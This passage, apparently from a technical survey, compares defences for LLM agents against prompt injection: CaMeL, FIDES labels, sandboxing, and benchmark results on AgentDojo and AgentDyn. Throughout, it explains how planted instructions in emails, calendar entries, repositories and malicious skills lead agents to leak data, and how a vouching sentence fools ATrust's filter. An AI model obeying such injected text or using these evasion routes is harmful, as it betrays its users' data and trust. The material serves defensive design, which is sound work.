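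At stages one and two, the summariser resembles the model without tools, since it reads and returns text. Stage two would improve with map-reduce, in which a separate copy of the model summarises each message and ordinary code lists the results. A stranger could still spoil the summary of their own message but could no longer make the summariser omit a colleague's warning.

Stage three again needs a redesign. A model without tools could decide whether each message is routine and draft a reply, and ordinary code could address the reply to the sender. The drafting model should see only that message and facts that anyone may know. If it could also search the employee's mailbox for an answer, a stranger could make it put private information into a reply that the plan allows. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that such information could be encoded in non-printing characters, which even a careful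 employee might miss.

With this redesign, the forwarding rule at stage four exposes no further private data, because the drafting model never had any. Customers may get unhelpful replies, though, because they ask for things the drafting model cannot look up. For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest an action selector with a fixed list of actions, such as retrieving a link to the customer's last order. The company would have to build that list and add a login, and until it did, the system would fail by giving unhelpful replies.

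### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, combines the code-then-execute pattern with a record of where each value came from. It works in five steps:

1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from outside text, a second model without tools extracts it.
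4. The interpreter labels each value with its source.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The program reads the calendar, has a model format the entries and emails the result to the boss's address. An instruction planted in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, because the user's request determined the steps and the recipient, but it can change the text of the schedule. A policy that blocks entries the boss has no right to see could reduce the remaining risk.

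Qu and colleagues say CaMeL fully enforces two of their four conditions for a secure agent: its actions follow from the user's instructions, and data goes only where it is allowed. CaMeL does not stop misleading text from biasing the model's judgement, and it assumes that tools work as described. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features inherited from Python make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends writing the plans in a purpose-built language.

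The first two stages of the summariser suit CaMeL well, since the steps are the same every day. At stage three, the program could read each message, check whether it is routine and reply if so. It would work poorly when a linked page requires logging in or opening a second page, because nobody could have written those steps before seeing the page.

At stage four, it is unclear whose request CaMeL should follow. CaMeL protects a system only if the plan comes from a trusted user, but a customer's email is also a request. If the company treats the customer as the user, a stranger writes the plan. If it treats the email as data, its staff must write plans in advance for everything customers may ask for.

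### Information flow control and FIDES

Information flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to determine where the data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Each label has two parts. The first, *i*, is T for trusted data or U for untrusted data. The second, *R*, is the set of people allowed to read the data. If the software makes *z* out of *x* and *y*, the label of *z* is

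(*i*<sub>x</sub> ⊔ *i*<sub>y</sub>, *R*<sub>x</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>y</sub>)

where T ⊔ T = T and every other combination gives U. In words, the result is trusted only if both sources were, and only people who could read both sources may read it. Nobody can say precisely which parts of its input a model used, so a model's output gets the combined label of everything it was given.

FIDES can then make two checks before a tool call. If the call has consequences, the choice of tool and the values passed to it must be trusted. If the call sends data, every recipient must be permitted to read that data. The operator can relax the first check for particular values, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message body.

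Suppose a supplier emails Maria to ask about prices, and a colleague has sent her a confidential note about them. Costa and colleagues suggest that the permitted readers of an email could be its sender and recipients. Only Maria could then read a draft that uses both messages, because {supplier, Maria} ∩ {colleague, Maria} = {Maria}. FIDES would block her from sending it to the supplier, however persuasive the supplier's email was.

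The simplest version of this system becomes useless because one email from a stranger makes the agent's whole input untrusted and blocks every later action that has consequences. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results behind names, as the dual LLM pattern does, but only when showing them would make the label more restrictive. The planning model can also query a second model about the hidden text and restrict the form of the answer.

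For instance, a user might ask the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The second model reads the emails and returns only yes or no to the planning model. If the answer is yes, the planning model has the second model extract the details and passes them to the calendar without reading them. A yes or no carries one bit of information, which is too little to hold an instruction, so the operator's policy can allow the agent to act on it. A stranger could still get a false meeting into the calendar. FIDES also doesn't prevent an observer from inferring information from the sequence of tool calls.

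At stages one and two, the summariser makes no tool calls that these checks would block. At stage three, FIDES would block most replies and links until the developer added restricted questions, such as "Is this message routine?", and a policy for links. Stage four would need no further security work if the software labelled each message by its real sender. It would mark customers' mail as untrusted, with only the customer and the employee as permitted readers, and the same checks would apply even if nobody had noticed the forwarding rule.

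### Sandboxing and least privilege

Any of these designs can contain mistakes, so the software underneath should also limit the damage. A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. Least privilege restricts what the agent's credentials allow. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends credentials that expire quickly, work only for the current task and stay out of the model's input. It also advises placing each limit close to what it protects. For example, a payment system would enforce its own spending threshold.

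OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that a developer has asked to fix a bug. The code repository contains text instructing the agent to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. The repository's rules block both changes, and the agent's credentials let it propose a fix but not merge it into the product. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but its changes can't reach production without another decision.

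The software that connects a model to its tools does not provide this isolation by itself. In IBM's penetration tests, Eykholt and colleagues opened a connection from the GitHub assistant's container to an outside server. A limit on outgoing connections could have stopped this even after the prompt injection succeeded.

Under least privilege, the summariser would have read-only access to the mailbox at stage two. At stage three, it could be allowed to save drafts but not send them, and a separate program without mailbox access could fetch the links. At stage four, the support address could have its own mailbox and credentials, which would keep the employee's mail out of strangers' reach. The administrator would have to choose this setup, because a sandbox would not block a forwarding rule.

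Sandboxes also struggle to stop attacks that use permitted actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if a sandbox allows outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still send stolen data in a plausible email. Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES can catch this because they check where the data in each message came from.

### Results on AgentDojo and AgentDyn

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Attackers plant instructions in the data that the agent reads. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on a plain agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. With the label checks on, no attacks succeeded against either the plain agent or FIDES. Without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, so hiding text behind names reduced successful attacks but did not stop them all.

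However, the researchers labeled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company cannot do this because it does not know in advance where attacks will come from. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often a company would label its data correctly.

The checks also prevented some legitimate work. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

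| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Plain agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered much of the lost work outside the travel tasks. In travel, the checks had hardly affected the plain agent. Some failures were unavoidable under the policy, as in several banking tasks that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Others happened because GPT-4o confused the names of hidden values. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so better models may reduce these naming failures.

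In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that AgentDojo makes strict designs look more practical than they are. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing new information. Costa and colleagues used a broader definition and found that in more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right steps depend on what the tools return.

Every task in AgentDyn requires the agent to replan and to follow at least one instruction in outside text, such as a request to log in first. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, and are combined with planted instructions to make 560 attack cases. The tasks average about seven steps, twice as many as AgentDojo's.

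The table gives results for GPT-4o. The last row is from *ATrust*, in which Zhang and Lu (2026) developed a more flexible design in response to these findings.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| PIGuard, which filters out suspected injections | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter, which chooses the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
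| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent, which updates tool permissions during the task | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which makes a plan and checks departures from it | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| ATrust | 63.3% | 61.1% | 4.4% |

CaMeL's zero completion rates are almost a direct result of the choice of tasks, because CaMeL fixes its plan in advance and every task required a new one. On AgentDojo, Zhang and Lu found that CaMeL completed between 32% and 52% of tasks across five models, compared with 67% to 90% for the same models without a defence. At most 0.54% of attacks on CaMeL succeeded. A company whose work is mostly routine can expect results closer to those on AgentDojo.

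The attack figures are less useful for predicting what would happen with current models. Li and colleagues used a well-known attack template and concentrated on older models, because newer ones had probably been trained on it. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so the results do not show how well a strict design would work when a person can approve exceptions. They did not test FIDES.

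Strict designs can also be slow and expensive because they often call several models. Wang and colleagues found that defences that control an agent's actions cost up to three times as much as running it without protection. ATrust increased token use by only 9% to 16%.

### Do strict designs block too much useful work?

Li and colleagues conclude that existing defences are far from ready for practical use. Their strongest argument is that a task can depend on ordinary instructions from outsiders. For example, a shopping site may email a one-time code and ask the customer to enter it. A design that ignores every outside instruction, or allows only steps the user mentioned, will be unable to complete the purchase.

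Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more optimistic about an email and calendar assistant. They think outside text would rarely need to determine the assistant's sequence of actions, so a sufficiently flexible plan would reduce its usefulness only slightly. The two positions are compatible because they concern different jobs. A summariser does much the same thing each time it runs, whereas a shopping agent must follow each site's procedure. The objection is therefore strong for general assistants and fairly weak for narrow tools, including many of those that companies connect to a mailbox or a support queue.

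ATrust is meant to make general assistants safer by expanding what they trust during a task. At first, only the user's request is trusted. When a tool returns text, a small, specially trained model divides it into passages and marks each as related or unrelated to the task, given what it has already accepted. ATrust condenses the related passages and adds them to the information that guides the next step. The model would accept an emailed login code but should reject an instruction to forward the inbox.

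The widening made ATrust more secure as well as more useful. In tests on AgentDyn with the smaller GPT-4o mini, 3.6% of attacks succeeded against ATrust. When Zhang and Lu made the system judge everything against the original request alone, the rate rose to 14.0%. They suggest the accepted information helps the model judge later passages.

But an attacker can try to fool the model that decides what is relevant. When Zhang and Lu added a sentence vouching for the outside sources, the attack success rate rose from 3.6% to 12.1%, compared with 50.2% without a defence. ATrust therefore makes attacks less likely to succeed but is not safe by construction. Relevance is also a poor test of honesty, since a fraudulent invoice is highly relevant to an agent asked to pay invoices.

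*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) bases an agent's limits on its past legitimate runs. The system records these runs, including where the agent got each value it passed to a tool, and compares new actions with the recorded patterns. If the comparison is inconclusive, it checks whether sensitive values are familiar and came from trusted sources. A language model judges the remaining cases. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn together, the system blocked 94.3% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs.

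This could suit a company with a long record of one agent doing one job. The remaining 5.7% of attacks would be a serious problem for an agent that can make payments and receive mail from anyone. FIDES and CaMeL give up more useful work in exchange for a guarantee, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm one successful attack could do.

### Does the design survive the next integration?

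Even a design that is safe by construction relies on someone describing the system correctly. If a later change makes the description false, the software will enforce the wrong rule. The changes below are examples of how this could happen.

| Design | What has to remain true | A change that could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of Two | Someone has counted the agent's properties correctly | A read-only connector gains the ability to write |
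| Dual LLM | No outside text reaches the model with tools | A developer gives that model the titles of support tickets |
| CaMeL | The person making the request is trusted | The company lets customers make requests |
| FIDES | Each source has the right label | Forwarding makes customers' mail appear to come from a colleague |
| ATrust | Relevant text is honest | An agent that drafts invoices starts receiving them from strangers |
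| Agent-Sentry | Sources marked as trusted contain no outsiders' text | The mail program starts adding unknown senders to the contact list |

Some of these changes would be easy to miss. Cline's developers, for example, copied the titles of public issues straight into their agent's prompt. Companies that turn customers' emails into Jira tickets could easily label the tickets as internal. FIDES would then treat a stranger's instruction as trusted and let it through.

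When an agent summarises a long session, the summary can make an outsider's text look like the user's own. FIDES has an advantage here because it keeps its labels outside the model. If it labelled the summary like any other model output, the summary would be untrusted whenever any part of the session was.

New tools are another risk, because both CaMeL and FIDES assume that tools are trustworthy. People who run OpenClaw can install add-on skills written by strangers. Qu and colleagues cite a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious skills in OpenClaw's public library to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. A malicious skill can read private files without persuading the model to do anything, so even a perfect plan would not help, and the sandbox would have to block the skill.

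The developer can at least decide what happens when someone forgets to update the description. OpenAI recommends keeping a connector's new actions blocked until the responsible person has reviewed them. A system like FIDES could treat every source without a label as untrusted. If an administrator connected a new mailbox and forgot to label it, the agent would not act on its messages. Someone would probably notice this nuisance within days, whereas a missing label that defaulted to trusted could go unnoticed until an attacker found it.
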